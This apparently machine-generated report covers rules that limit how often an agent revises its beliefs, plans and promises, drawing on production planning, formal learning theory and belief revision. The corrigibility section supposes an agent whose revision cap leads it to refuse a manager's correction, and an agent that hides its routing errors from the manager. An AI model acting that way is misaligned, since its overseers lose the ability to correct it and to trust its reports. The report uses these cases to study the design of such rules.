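# Limiting how often an agent may change its mind about a commitment

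## What it means to limit an agent's changes of mind

A limit on changes of mind is a rule that restricts how often, or under what conditions, an agent may revise the beliefs, plans and promises it acts on when new information gives it reason to. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Manufacturers already use such rules when they freeze part of a production schedule, and researchers have begun to propose them for AI agents that make plans on people's behalf. Any such rule has to be strict enough that others can rely on the agent, but loose enough that the agent can still learn and take correction.

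A food distributor might use an agent to plan its weekly deliveries. On Monday morning the agent publishes a plan for Thursday, with ten stops. A supermarket hires four people to unload at six in the morning, a hospital kitchen plans its menu around a crate of fish, and a haulage firm reserves three lorries for the day and turns other customers away. Meanwhile, the agent keeps receiving news, such as a flood warning near a bridge, a ship running late, and a corrected order.

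Suppose the agent acts on all of it. On Monday night it moves the supermarket's delivery to Friday because of the flood warning. On Tuesday the warning lapses and the agent moves the delivery back to Thursday. On Wednesday afternoon it picks Friday again, to save forty pounds of fuel. Each change is an improvement by the agent's own measure, but the supermarket is left paying four people on Thursday to unload a delivery that won't arrive that day.

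Production planners call this nervousness. *A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems*, a simulation study of the systems that factories use to plan their orders for materials, describes how a change in the size or timing of an order at one level of production can lead to changes at other levels. *Tool for Nervousness Analysis in a Rolling Planning Environment via Historical Data* treats one company's plan changes as a source of uncertainty for the other companies in its supply chain. *Revisiting Rescheduling MRP Nervousness and the Bullwhip Effect* finds no established cost function for nervousness in the literature, and instead examines its effect on inventory and capacity costs.

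An agent that never reconsiders Monday's plan fails in a different way. The bridge closes on Tuesday, but the agent still sends three lorries carrying the hospital's fish that way early on Thursday, and they get stuck at the barrier. In *Commitments and conventions*, a 1993 review of how programs coordinate with one another, Jennings held that commitments should be fairly stable, since otherwise there is little point in making them, but that they should "not be irrevocable". The same tension arises in planners built on language models. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) describes it as a choice of how far ahead to commit, since a long plan risks failed actions when its assumptions prove wrong, while planning one step at a time requires more calls to the model.

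### Beliefs, plans and promises

Jennings uses "commitment" to mean a pledge, which can be about what to believe or what to do. This report uses the word somewhat more broadly, to make work from different fields easier to compare. Here, a commitment is a belief, plan or promise that an agent treats as settled and that the agent or others rely on. Who is worse off when a commitment changes depends on whether it is a belief, a plan or a promise.

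The distributor's agent believes that the ship will dock on Wednesday. If it has told nobody, revising that belief affects only the agent, which has to recheck whatever it derived from the old date. Changing its plan also harms the supermarket, which has read the plan and hired people, even if the agent never guaranteed anything. A promise also gives the recipient a claim on the agent. If the agent has promised the hospital kitchen its fish by six on Thursday, the kitchen may hold the agent to that or release it, and breaking the promise wrongs the kitchen as well as inconveniencing it. It also does wider harm because, as Michael observes in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment*, commitments are part of what makes people willing to rely on each other at all.

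An agent's beliefs, plans and promises can change separately. If the agent learns that the ship will dock at three instead of nine, it can update its belief without changing its plan. It can also change the route and still keep every promise. A strict limit on broken promises is therefore compatible with complete freedom to update beliefs, and most partners would probably ask for that combination. A limit on belief changes is stranger, because it can leave the agent holding, or at least stating, a view that its evidence no longer supports.

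Much of the work on belief uses probabilities. Before the agent reads Tuesday's river report, it gives a 20 per cent probability to the bridge closing. This is its prior. Suppose a report like Tuesday's comes before 90 per cent of closures, but also appears on 15 per cent of the occasions when the bridge stays open. Bayes' rule then raises the probability to 60 per cent. This is the posterior, and it becomes the prior for the next report.

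An agent's probability that a bridge will close shifts a little with every piece of news, and few people would call each shift a change of mind. Counting changes of mind requires stated answers, such as "the bridge will close", and a rule for when a probability becomes an answer.

### What counts as a change

Learning theory supplies the most exact definition. In *Mind Change Efficient Learning*, Luo and Schulte consider a learner that reads data one item at a time and after each item gives either an answer or a question mark, which stands for "no answer for now". The learner changes its mind when its output differs from the previous one, unless the previous one was a question mark. A first answer therefore doesn't count as a change of mind. Likewise, an agent that updates its plan from "day to be confirmed" to "Thursday" hasn't changed its mind, because it had not yet named a day that anyone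 could rely on.

People don't consistently call going back from "Thursday" to "day to be confirmed" a change of mind, so it helps to distinguish mind changes from retractions. A mind change, in the narrow sense, replaces one stated answer, plan or promise with a different one. A retraction gives up an answer previously asserted, whether or not a new one takes its place. Bradley (2017), in *Changing Your Mind*, a chapter on how rational attitudes change, gives reasons for retracting an answer without replacing it, such as discovering that the evidence behind a belief is unreliable or that two experts disagree. Bradley argues that classical Bayesian models cannot represent this well because they assume an agent that has an opinion about everything.

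If the distributor's rule counted only direct replacements, the agent could go from "Thursday" to "day to be confirmed" and an hour later to "Friday", and neither step would count. Counting retractions prevents this. So does Luo and Schulte's definition, which counts going from an answer to the question mark as a change of mind.

An agent can also reconsider a commitment, which means deliberating about it again, without revising it. On Tuesday it may spend ten minutes weighing Friday against Thursday and keep Thursday. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, insists that the question of when to reopen a decision be kept separate from the question of how to revise it. (Cariani works within the intention-based view of planning, on which a settled intention keeps rival options out of consideration by default.) Reconsideration uses the agent's time and computing power but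 doesn't affect the supermarket, whereas revision leaves four people standing in an empty loading bay. If the aim is to save thought, the limit belongs on reconsideration, and the test for reopening a question has to take less computation than the deliberation it would start. An agent that aims to spare its partners should limit revision instead, and can reconsider as often as it likes.

### A cap, a price, a threshold or a timetable

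The simplest limit is a revision budget: the agent may change the published plan at most twice between Monday and Thursday. Luo and Schulte's formal version gives the learner a counter that must fall with every mind change. If the counter starts at two and falls in whole numbers down to zero, a third change is impossible. But their learner must also reach the right answer whatever data it receives, so a bound of two exists only for problems where two changes are always enough. The distributor's manager has no assurance that two will be enough. The agent may use both on minor changes on Tuesday and have none left when the bridge closes.

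A revision price charges the agent for each change but does not limit how many changes it makes. With a flat charge of £300, the agent will not move the supermarket's delivery to save £40 of fuel, but it will reroute around a closed bridge, and it can do so five times in a bad week. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) instead bases the price on the distance between the old plan and the new one, counted as the actions that appear in one but not in the other. Moving one delivery from Thursday to Friday deletes an action and adds one, a distance of two; rebuilding all ten stops could come to twenty. Tewari also considers a two-part tariff, with a fixed fee because any change triggers a fresh review and a further fee for each altered action. The charge makes the agent account for other people having arranged their affairs around the plan, which its own objective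 would otherwise leave out. The rate is hard to set because there is no agreed measure of what nervousness costs. If the charge exists only in the agent's calculations, it deters revisions but does not compensate the supermarket for paying idle staff.

Under a threshold rule, the agent may revise only when evidence, damage or expected gain passes a set level. For an agent that considers only today's decision, a threshold of £300 on the gain has the same effect as a price of £300 per revision. But if the agent looks ahead and expects to reverse itself tomorrow, a price gives it a reason to wait, since it would pay twice, whereas a threshold lets it switch back and forth for free. Thresholds can also refer to things other than money. Tewari measures damage by counting the actions that a disruption breaks and those that depend on them, as a share of all remaining actions. If the closed bridge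 blocks one of ten remaining stops and four later stops depend on it, the damage is five out of ten, or one half.

Cariani discusses thresholds on reconsideration, one of which reopens the question only if

value of the new option − value of the current goal > *v*.

A large *v* makes for a stubborn agent. At the other extreme, an infinitely negative *v* sends every option to full deliberation.

Finally, the distributor could fix revision dates in advance, say noon on Tuesday and noon on Wednesday, and allow no changes in between. Setting two dates also caps the number of revisions at two. Factories use a similar method, the rolling schedule, which Lin, Krajewski and colleagues describe in *The effects of environmental factors on the design of master production scheduling*. The firm replans at regular intervals and freezes part of the schedule each time, and it must choose both the interval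 and the size of the frozen part. Cariani objects to such rules on the grounds that an agent should think again because it or its surroundings have changed, not because time has passed. The objection has force if the bridge closes at one o'clock on Tuesday, because the distributor could not change the plan until noon on Wednesday. Still, this is the only one of the rules under which the supermarket knows exactly when to check the plan.

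### Changes that someone else orders

So far the agent has made every change on its own initiative. Now suppose that on Wednesday, after the agent has made all the changes the cap allows, the distributor's operations manager learns that the lettuce is contaminated and orders the agent to cancel four stops. If the cap applies to this order, it gives the agent a reason to refuse correction, even though it was meant to protect the partners.

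The manager is the agent's principal, the person or body that it acts for and that may correct it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, uses the word for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes principals from third parties, whose interests count but who do not give the model instructions. The supermarket is a third party.

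Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction, changed goals or shutdown from its principal without resisting. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates this from the narrower problem of building an agent that shuts down when asked, does not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Corrigibility also requires, among other things, that the agent not deceive, and that it preserve its safety measures and repair them if they break. A delivery agent that halts the lorries on request but hides Tuesday's routing errors from the manager would meet the narrower requirements but would not be corrigible. Askell and colleagues distinguish corrigibility from blind obedience. A corrigible agent may tell the manager that cancelling is a mistake, so long as it does not work to undermine the order.

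A limit can allow for all this by covering only the changes that the agent starts, but this requires a way to tell them from the manager's. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes corrigible goals as goals that allow changes "requested through designated channels". A designated channel would stop the supermarket from passing off its own wishes as the manager's orders. The manager's changes would still disrupt the supermarket, because moving a delivery to Friday leaves the same four people idle whoever ordered it. Anyone measuring how steady the plan looks from outside should therefore count both kinds of change, even if the budget covers only one.

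### Steady, foreseeable, undoable

Stability is how little an agent's commitments change over time. Predictability is how well others can foresee what the agent will do, including when it will revise. An agent can have either one without the other, though people often confuse them, perhaps because stable agents are usually easy to predict. Suppose an agent changes its delivery plan only once in a year, but does so at five in the morning on the day of the delivery, for a reason nobody outside could have seen. That agent is very stable, but its partners had no warning that day. Another agent issues new delivery times at five every afternoon, and the supermarket hires its unloaders at six. This agent may revise its plan two hundred times a year without ever causing the supermarket to waste an unloader's shift.

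Published rules improve predictability more than stability. Askell and colleagues make the general point that clear rules are more predictable and transparent than judgment, but judgment adapts better to new situations. A threshold helps the agent's partners only if they can observe the quantity it refers to. For example, they can check whether a bridge is closed, but not how much the agent expects to gain.

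An agent may also have to tell others when it drops a commitment. Under one of Jennings's sample rules, an agent that drops a commitment as unattainable must inform everyone whose own commitments strongly depend on it, but must inform those with weaker ties only if communication lines are not overloaded. The hospital, waiting for its only supply of fish, would be told at once, while a shop that had hoped for leftover space in the lorry might not be.

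An action's reversibility is how fully its effects can be undone and what undoing them takes. On Monday at nine, the agent can restore a deleted line in the plan at no cost. By Tuesday the supermarket has hired people, and undoing the arrangement costs a shift's wages. Once the fish has thawed, it can't be safely refrozen, even if the agent revises the plan. A change of mind can also be hard to reverse. For example, if the agent cancels a lorry in a busy week, another customer takes it, and the agent can't restore Thursday's plan even if it changes its mind again an hour later.

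### Where the evidence comes from

Several fields study how tightly to limit revision. Learning theorists can prove how many changes of mind a problem requires of any learner that reaches the truth. In *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, Schulte (2001) treats steady convergence, meaning convergence that avoids retractions, as an aim of inquiry alongside reaching the truth and reaching it quickly, and asks when each is feasible. Probability theory can bound how far a consistent believer's confidence should swing, and other proofs measure how much accuracy a learner loses when it may update only so often. These results are certain under their assumptions, but none of them can be used to quantify the supermarket's wasted shift.

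Economists and game theorists model what happens when other parties respond to a commitment that its maker can partly undo. Their conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions about what each party knows and wants, as is also true of formal models of correction by a principal. Philosophers ask whether having made a decision gives an agent any reason to keep to it, which measurement cannot settle. Simulations can compare replanning rules under controlled rates of change, but only within the simulated environments.

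Experiments and field trials show what happens when people face a limit, but the findings may not apply to software. Tests of language models study the software directly, but they show only how particular models behaved on particular tasks, and developers replace those models within months.

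## Proofs of how many changes of mind a learning problem forces

A revision budget is safe only if it covers every change of mind the problem can force. For some problems, mathematicians can prove exactly how many changes that is. The proofs come from formal learning theory, which grew out of work by the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963 and by E. Mark Gold, who in 1967 modelled how a child works out a grammar from the sentences it hears.

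Gold's standard of success is identification in the limit. A learner meets this standard if, whichever candidate is true and in whatever order the data arrive, it gives the true answer at every stage from some point on. The learner may never know that it has reached that point.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), which Schulte revised in June 2026, illustrates this with ravens. A bird-watcher says "all ravens are black" until a raven of another colour turns up, and from then on says "not all ravens are black". The bird-watcher changes answer at most once and always ends up right, provided that a non-black raven eventually appears if one exists. A sceptic who never goes beyond the evidence does worse, because if all ravens are black, the sceptic never says so.

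The same entry has a harder example. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. No sample refutes either answer, since the swans of the wrong colour might be the exceptions. A learner can succeed by switching whenever more than 70 per cent of the swans seen so far have the other colour, but no budget is large enough for this problem. An opponent who chooses which swans the learner sees can show black swans until the learner answers "black", then white swans until it answers "white", and so on. The learner has to switch each time, because if it never did, it would be wrong if all the remaining swans had the colour being shown. Most of the proofs below rely on an opponent of this kind.

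### Problems with a fixed bound

In one of Luo and Schulte's examples, the learner sees points from an unknown subspace of three-dimensional space. The subspace may be the origin alone, a line or plane through the origin, or the whole space. The learner always guesses the smallest subspace that contains every point seen so far. Each change of mind raises the dimension of the guess by at least one, and the dimension cannot exceed three, so the learner changes its mind at most three times.

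No learner can guarantee fewer than three changes of mind. An opponent can repeat the origin until the learner answers "the origin alone", which it must eventually do because that may be the correct answer. The opponent then shows points on one line until the learner answers with that line, and does the same with a plane containing the line and then with points outside the plane. A learner limited to two changes would end on a wrong answer, or on none, for at least one subspace and one order of the data. The bound is higher in more dimensions, so no single limit is enough for every such problem. *Language Learning with a Bounded Number of Mind Changes* (Lange and Zeugmann, 1993) established infinite hierarchies of this sort for families of formal languages.

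Particle physics contains a problem with the same structure. Physicists explain why certain reactions never happen by positing conservation laws that forbid them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the optimal rule is to adopt the laws that allow every observed reaction and forbid as many unobserved ones as possible. With *n* known particles, a learner following this rule changes its mind at most *n* times. On present data, the rule's predictions agree exactly with the Standard Model's conservation laws for charge, baryon number and the lepton numbers. Schulte, in *From Learning Theory to Particle Physics*, puts the number of particles at 193. A limit of 193 changes is too high to restrain an agent much, and it doesn't show how often physicists actually changed their minds.

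### Bounds that depend on the data

Now suppose the unknown set contains every whole number from some number *i* upward. The learner sees its members in any order and guesses "everything from *m* upward", where *m* is the smallest number seen so far. If the first number is 5, the learner can change its guess at most five times, because only 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 could lower it. But no finite bound holds before the first number arrives, because that number could be arbitrarily large and every smaller number could follow in descending order.

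The learner in this problem can name a bound on its mind changes as soon as it has seen one number, so it would be misleading to say that the problem has "no bound". Freivalds and Smith (1993) and Ambainis, Jain and Sharma (1999) studied limits that cover this case by using a counter that moves down through the ordinals. The ordinals extend the whole numbers, and the first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite ones. A counter that starts at ω can drop to any finite number, and from there it can fall only finitely often. In this problem, the counter falls from ω to 5 when the learner sees the 5, and then by at least one at each change of mind.

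Larger ordinals let the learner postpone its final limit for longer. With a counter that starts at ω·2, the learner can name a finite number of changes, use them up, and then name a second and final number. But every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so a learner with any ordinal counter must eventually stop changing its mind.

Some solvable problems have no ordinal counter. One example is the collection of all finite sets of whole numbers. A learner that guesses exactly the set of numbers it has seen will succeed, since a finite set eventually runs out of new members. Suppose some successful learner also had an ordinal counter. An opponent shows it the number 0 until it answers {0}, then adds 1 until it answers {0, 1}, then adds 2, and so on. At every stage the data still fit infinitely many finite sets, so the opponent can always force another change. The counter would then have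 to decrease forever, which is impossible for ordinals.

The same argument explains why Gold's results were so discouraging. If we add the set of all whole numbers to the finite sets as another candidate, the opponent's sequence lists that candidate in full, and the learner changes its mind infinitely often on it. So no learner can identify this enlarged collection, even in the limit. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) calls Gold's results "drastically negative" and asks how much a learner gains from giving a short list of guesses at each step. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) notes that identification fails even for the regular languages, a relatively simple class, whereas learners can generate new valid strings for every countable collection.

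A learner can sometimes be sure of making only finitely many errors, even without a bound on their number. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (Lu, 2026) establishes when this is possible for a learner that predicts yes-or-no labels and then sees the correct ones. For example, a learner predicting whether each number belongs to an unknown finite set can answer "no" for every new number and err once for each member. Lu shows that success is possible exactly when all finite records of labelled examples can be put in a single order that meets two requirements. First, if two records contradict each other, the earliest record contained in one must differ from the earliest record contained in the other. Second, the records that fit any one possible correct labelling must contain no endless descending sequence. The learner bases its predictions on the earliest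 record contained in the examples it has seen, and each error moves it to an earlier one, so it makes only finitely many errors. Unlike an ordinal counter, this order limits the descent separately for each possible correct labelling and need not give a bound for the whole problem. Lu developed the proof with OpenAI's GPT models and formalised the main result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs.

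### Calculating the bound

Luo and Schulte prove a theorem that gives the smallest possible bound for any problem of this type. It uses accumulation order, which Georg Cantor introduced in 1883. A candidate is isolated if some finite set of data fits it and no other candidate. Isolated candidates have order 0. Removing them may isolate some of the remaining candidates, because rivals that fit the same data are gone. These newly isolated candidates have order 1, and repeating the process gives the higher orders. The accumulation order of the problem is the smallest ordinal that no candidate's order exceeds.

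In three-dimensional space, three independent points fit only the whole space, so the whole space has order 0. Once it is removed, two independent points fit only one plane, so planes have order 1. Lines have order 2, and the origin alone has order 3. For the sets of numbers from *i* upward, the number 0 fits only the set that starts at 0. Once that set is removed, the number 1 fits only the set that starts at 1, and so on. The set that starts at *i* therefore has order *i*, and the problem as a whole has order ω. For the finite sets, any finite data also fit larger sets, so no set is isolated and the procedure cannot remove any of them.

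The theorem is that a learner can identify the truth with mind-change bound α if and only if the accumulation order is at most α. No learner can do better, as a candidate of order 3 illustrates. Any finite data that fit it also fit another candidate of order at least 2. An opponent who supplies the data can wait until the learner adopts the first candidate, switch to data for the other, and then repeat this at lower orders. A learner can achieve the bound by answering with a question mark until one candidate has a higher order than every other candidate that fits the data. It adopts that candidate and keeps it until new data leave a different one with the highest order. The highest remaining order falls each time the learner switches, so it can switch at most α times.

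The theorem allows learning methods that no computer could carry out. Lange and Zeugmann characterised the problems that computable learners can solve within a bounded number of changes of mind, using a condition that involves finite sets a program can generate. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) uses a related idea, the limit points of a topology, to determine when a learner can identify a language even though the data never list all of it.

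A learner can stay within the bound for a whole problem and still make unnecessary changes of mind. In the problem of numbers from *i* upward, a learner that has seen 5 could allow itself ten more changes and still stay within a counter that started at ω. Luo and Schulte therefore define a uniformly optimal learner, which achieves the best possible bound from every point at which its current answer fits the data. It never drops an answer that fits the data before the highest remaining order falls.

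This can mean waiting, as in Luo and Schulte's example of learning patterns in which *x* stands for any non-empty string, so that 1*x* covers every longer string that starts with 1. If the learner first sees the string 10, the patterns 1*x*, *x*0 and *x* all fit. An earlier algorithm by Dana Angluin picks one of the two narrowest, say 1*x*. The next string, 00, forces it to change to *x*0, and the string 11 then forces it to change to *x*. A uniformly optimal learner answers with a question mark after 10, with *x*0 after 00, and with *x* after 11. It changes its mind once instead of twice, but it has no answer after the first string, and the mind-change count doesn't include that delay.

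For patterns with any number of variables, nobody had a formula for the bound when Luo (2005), in *Compute Inclusion Depth of a Pattern*, posed the question as an open problem, which Luo posted again in 2026. The depth of a pattern is the length of the longest chain of ever-wider patterns from it up to the pattern that covers everything. The pattern 0*x*1 has depth 4, so a learner that starts there may have to change its mind four times as the data widen. Luo conjectures that the depth is always

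2 × (length of the pattern) − (number of distinct variables) − 1.

For 0*x*1, the formula gives 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. Luo's program checked the inequality behind the formula for all patterns of up to seven symbols. A proof of the inequality would let a computer work out the bound in time proportional to the pattern's length.

### Green emeralds and "grue" ones

A bound on mind changes can also determine which answer to give now. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined an emerald as "grue" if it is green and is examined before a certain time *t*, or if it is blue and is not examined before *t*. Every green emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally well, and Goodman asked why anyone should prefer the second.

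Schulte's answer is to count mind changes. Suppose that either all emeralds are green or all are grue for some unknown *t*. A learner that answers "green" until it sees a blue emerald changes its mind at most once, because the first blue emerald fixes *t*. Suppose another learner sees one green emerald and predicts that emeralds will be blue from the third onward. An opponent can make it change its mind twice by showing it green emeralds until it switches to "green", and then showing it a blue one. Each grue candidate has accumulation order 0, since a blue emerald settles it, and "all green" has order 1.

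Rewording the hypotheses makes no difference, because the argument depends only on which observations rule out which candidates. The result can change with the list of candidates, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions versions of the riddle in which the same reasoning favours a grue prediction. The bound alone also lets a learner say nothing for a while. Schulte rules this out by also requiring the learner to reach the truth in the shortest possible time, which leaves only the natural rule.

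### When evidence never refutes anything outright

A single blue emerald refutes "all emeralds are green", but statistical data rarely refute a hypothesis outright. Even a million tails in a row are logically compatible with a coin that favours heads. For such data, learning theorists ask only that a method be consistent, meaning that its chance of giving the true answer approaches 100 per cent as the sample grows. The counterpart of a retraction is a drop, as the sample grows, in the method's chance of giving a particular answer.

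*Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification* (Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, 2012) proves that in some problems every consistent method can be forced into any number of near-complete reversals. The argument starts with the simpler question of whether the average of some quantity is exactly zero.

Suppose the average is zero. At some sample size, a consistent method must have a 99 per cent chance of answering "zero". Now suppose instead that the average differs from zero by so little that samples of that size look almost the same. The method will still answer "zero" about 99 per cent of the time at that size. But because it is consistent, at some larger sample size it must have a 99 per cent chance of answering "not zero". Its chance of answering "zero" therefore falls from about 99 per cent to at most 1 per cent, and no consistent method can avoid this drop.

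The argument extends to any chain of theories in which each theory can approximate the one before it as closely as one likes. If theory A is true, there is a sample size at which the method almost certainly answers A. Some version of B is so close to A that the method still gives that answer at that size when B is true, though at some later size it almost certainly answers B. Some version of C is close enough to that version of B that the method gives the same answers at both sizes. When that version of C is true, the method answers A, then B, and eventually C, so it retracts twice. In the same way, a chain with *k* steps forces *k* retractions.

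Causal questions supply such chains. If two variables X and Y are correlated, the data alone may not show which one causes the other. A third variable Z can settle the direction if it is linked to X but not directly to Y, and the pattern of dependence shows that Z and Y are separate causes of X. So a very weak link between Z and X, visible only in a huge sample, can reverse the direction that the method infers between X and Y. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson show that every variable so far unconnected to the rest can add one more reversal. In practice there are always more unmeasured variables, so they regard the supply of possible reversals as endless. The reversals can happen however strong the link between X and Y is, which matters to anyone who plans to change Y by changing X.

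They also ran four published algorithms (PC, CPC, FCI and GES) on samples from a causal network they had specified. At each sample size they ran 100 trials and counted how often each algorithm drew the arrow correctly, from X to Y, and how often it drew it backwards. The algorithms tended to draw it correctly, then backwards, then correctly again as the samples grew. GES dropped the true arrow but tended not to draw the false one until they adjusted a few of the link strengths. PC and FCI also made an avoidable reversal at around 10,000 observations. At that size, PC's tests missed a real dependence about a third of the time, and PC then chose a direction even though the opposite one was equally simple and fitted the data equally well. CPC, which makes further checks before it draws an arrow, avoided this reversal.

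The theorem applies to observational data when the true network might be any linear Gaussian one (each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus bell-shaped noise) or any network of variables with finitely many values. By contrast, a researcher who finds no effect in a large randomised experiment can at least conclude that any effect is small. Other researchers have found methods that avoid retractions when the noise isn't Gaussian, but these methods draw no causal conclusion until the non-Gaussian noise is detectable in the data. The simulations show that real algorithms can flip, but they don't show that flips are common, because Kelly and Mayo-Wilson chose the link strengths to produce them. The theorem guarantees only that some network that causes flips lies arbitrarily close to any starting point.

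Common statistical methods can become less likely to find the truth as the sample grows. A vaccine trial, for example, might have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect with 1,000 patients but only an 80 per cent chance with 1,500. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Konstantin Genin showed that in many situations a method can keep every such drop, from one sample size to the next, below a chosen threshold.

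### Simplicity as a way to avoid retractions

Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, argues that Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler theories, is useful because it helps a learner avoid unnecessary reversals. Kelly judges a method by how many false answers it gives on the way to the truth, how many reversals it makes and how late they come. He proves that a method minimises these in the worst case if and only if it always picks the simplest theory that fits the data and keeps it while it remains the simplest.

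Suppose theory A predicts no effect, and theory B predicts a faint effect that may take any amount of data to detect. If a learner adopts B before the effect appears, the effect can stay hidden until the learner retreats to A, as it must in case A is true. If the effect then appears, the learner has to return to B, making two changes where a learner that began with A makes one. The argument works even if the world isn't simple. A theory is "simple" here if it is high in the order that comes from removing isolated candidates, so its simplicity doesn't depend on its wording. When two theories are equally simple, the learner should wait. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, extend the result to methods that involve chance.

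Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham’s Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, accepts that preferring simplicity is a sensible strategy but denies that it gives anyone reason to trust the theory it selects. Passengers board an aircraft because they expect accepted aerodynamics to hold tomorrow. A grue-like rival fits all the evidence so far but implies that aircraft will fall out of the sky tomorrow. If we prefer the accepted theory because it is simpler, and the only merit of preferring simpler theories is fewer changes of mind in the long run, the passengers have no reason to expect a safe flight.

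According to Fitzpatrick, Kelly holds that efficiency is more than a convenience because it helps people reach true beliefs quickly and keep them. Fitzpatrick considers two replies Kelly could make. The first is that nobody has solved the problem of induction, so a guarantee of efficiency is the most anyone can have. Fitzpatrick answers that prediction is too central to science for an account of scientific method to give up on it. The second is that a learner could assign probabilities to theories and justify those probabilities by their efficiency. Fitzpatrick answers that such probabilities would still have nothing to do with whether tomorrow's predictions come true.

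I find nothing in Kelly's theorem that meets the aircraft objection.

The objection is weaker against using the theorem to design a revision rule, because the rule that minimizes how many changes can be forced does so whether or not its current answer deserves confidence. But anyone who has to act on that answer today needs another reason to rely on it.

### Learners that may not go back

A different kind of limit forbids the learner to return to an answer it has abandoned. A learner that obeys this limit is called decisive, and *Learning from Informants* (2018) credits the condition to Osherson, Stob and Weinstein (1982). The paper credits a related condition, non-U-shaped learning, to Baliga, Case and colleagues (2008). A non-U-shaped learner never abandons a correct answer, so it never goes from right to wrong and back to right.

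A decisive learner never returns to an answer it has abandoned, so if it succeeds, it never abandoned the right one and is therefore also non-U-shaped. *Classifying different criteria for learning algebraic structures* (2024) proves that the two conditions coincide for learning algebraic structures. A learner that never abandons the right answer can safely rule out every answer it has abandoned, because all of them were wrong.

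Whether the ban reduces what can be learned depends on the problem and on the learner's memory. *Maps for Learning Indexable Classes* (2020) finds no reduction when the learner remembers all its data in order and a program can list the candidate languages and decide what belongs to each. But in part of the proof, the learner replaces premature guesses with placeholder hypotheses that contradict every candidate. It never abandons a correct answer because it withholds correct answers until it is ready to keep them, and the placeholders would be useless to anyone relying on it. *A Map of Update Constraints in Inductive Inference* (2014) shows that the ban does reduce what can be learned for broader families of languages, by constructing a collection that a learner can identify but cannot identify decisively.

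An iterative learner sees one new item at a time and can store what it has learned only in its current answer. *Learning Languages in the Limit from Positive Information* (2020) describes a collection of languages that no iterative learner can learn without dropping a correct answer and later returning to it, although another kind of learner can avoid this. A ban on returning to abandoned answers could therefore do more harm to an agent that keeps no record of its evidence.

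The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers a more lenient standard, proposed by Genin and Kelly, that counts only changes from a true answer to a false one. If all emeralds are green, a learner can try one grue hypothesis after another without penalty, because each change replaces one false answer with another. In the raven problem, the bird-watcher still does better under this standard. A learner that starts with "some raven is not black" may give up that true answer after a long run of black ravens and have to return to it when a white one appears.

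### Small changes can go on forever

An agent might change its mind less often if it makes each revision as small as possible. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) studies such a rule. The agent ranks the possibilities by plausibility and believes the one at the top. After an observation, it moves the most plausible possibilities that fit the observation to the top and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged.

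This rule can fail with only three possibilities. Suppose a crate holds only apples, only pears, or both, and the agent sees one fruit at a time. Seeing apples never rules out "both", so to be able to learn that the crate holds only apples, the agent must rank "only apples" above "both". It must rank "only pears" above "both" for the same reason. Now suppose the crate holds both. The rule moves "only apples" to the top when an apple appears and "only pears" to the top when a pear appears. "Both" stays at the bottom, so the agent can switch between the two wrong answers forever. A more drastic rule, which permanently deletes every possibility that conflicts with an observation, reaches "both" as soon as each fruit has appeared.

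Baccini and colleagues also show that an agent using minimal revision can learn any problem in which finitely many observations settle the answer for certain, provided it starts by ranking all possibilities equally. With a suitable starting ranking, minimal revision also works when there are finitely many possibilities and the agent can observe that something is false as well as that it is true.

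Errors undo some of these guarantees, even if later reports correct every error. Suppose an agent that uses minimal revision wants to know whether a bridge is open and whether a ship has docked, and ranks all four combinations equally. The bridge is open and the ship has not docked. The agent hears "docked", "closed" and "open", and from then on only "not docked". When it hears "open", it still believes that the ship has docked, so it moves only the combination of an open bridge and a docked ship to the top. Once it hears "not docked", the two combinations in which the ship has not docked tie at the top, and the agent never settles whether the bridge is open. Deleting possibilities is worse here, because the first error permanently deletes the truth. A third rule still reaches the truth after errors of this kind. It moves every possibility that fits an observation above every one that doesn't,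 without deleting any, but it changes the ranking more at each step than minimal revision does.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

All these bounds describe the worst truth and the worst order of data, so they do not predict how many changes a learner will make on a typical problem. A rule with a better worst case can change its answer more often on average. Suppose that, of a hundred bird species, one is entirely black and each of the other 99 includes an off-colour individual, which always turns up between the second bird examined and the thousandth. A bird-watcher who starts each time with "all black" changes answer 99 times in total. A rival who starts with "not all black" and switches to "all black" after a thousand black birds changes answer once. Yet the rival's worst case is two changes for a species, against the bird-watcher's one. Fitzpatrick notes that Kelly makes no claim about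 the expected number of retractions.

The theorems also count every change equally, whether it does no harm or leaves four people waiting at an empty loading bay. They assume that the truth stays fixed while the learner looks for it. But the food distributor's bridge may close on Tuesday, open on Wednesday and close again on Thursday, and an agent that tracks it correctly changes its answer each time. Accumulation order does not limit changes of this kind, and an agent banned from returning to old answers would be wrong on Thursday.

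Any claim about averages requires assigning probabilities to the candidates. Probability theory then limits the expected swings in a consistent believer's confidence, even in problems where an opponent could force any number of reversals.

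## Proofs of how often a consistent believer's confidence can swing

A consistent believer has degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability and revises them by Bayes' rule. Philosophers call such an agent coherent, which avoids confusion with the statistical use of "consistent" for methods that eventually reach the truth. An opponent who chooses the evidence can still drive a coherent agent's confidence up and down, just as it can force a learner to retract. But the agent must assign a low probability to a long series of large swings, and several theorems show how low that probability must be.

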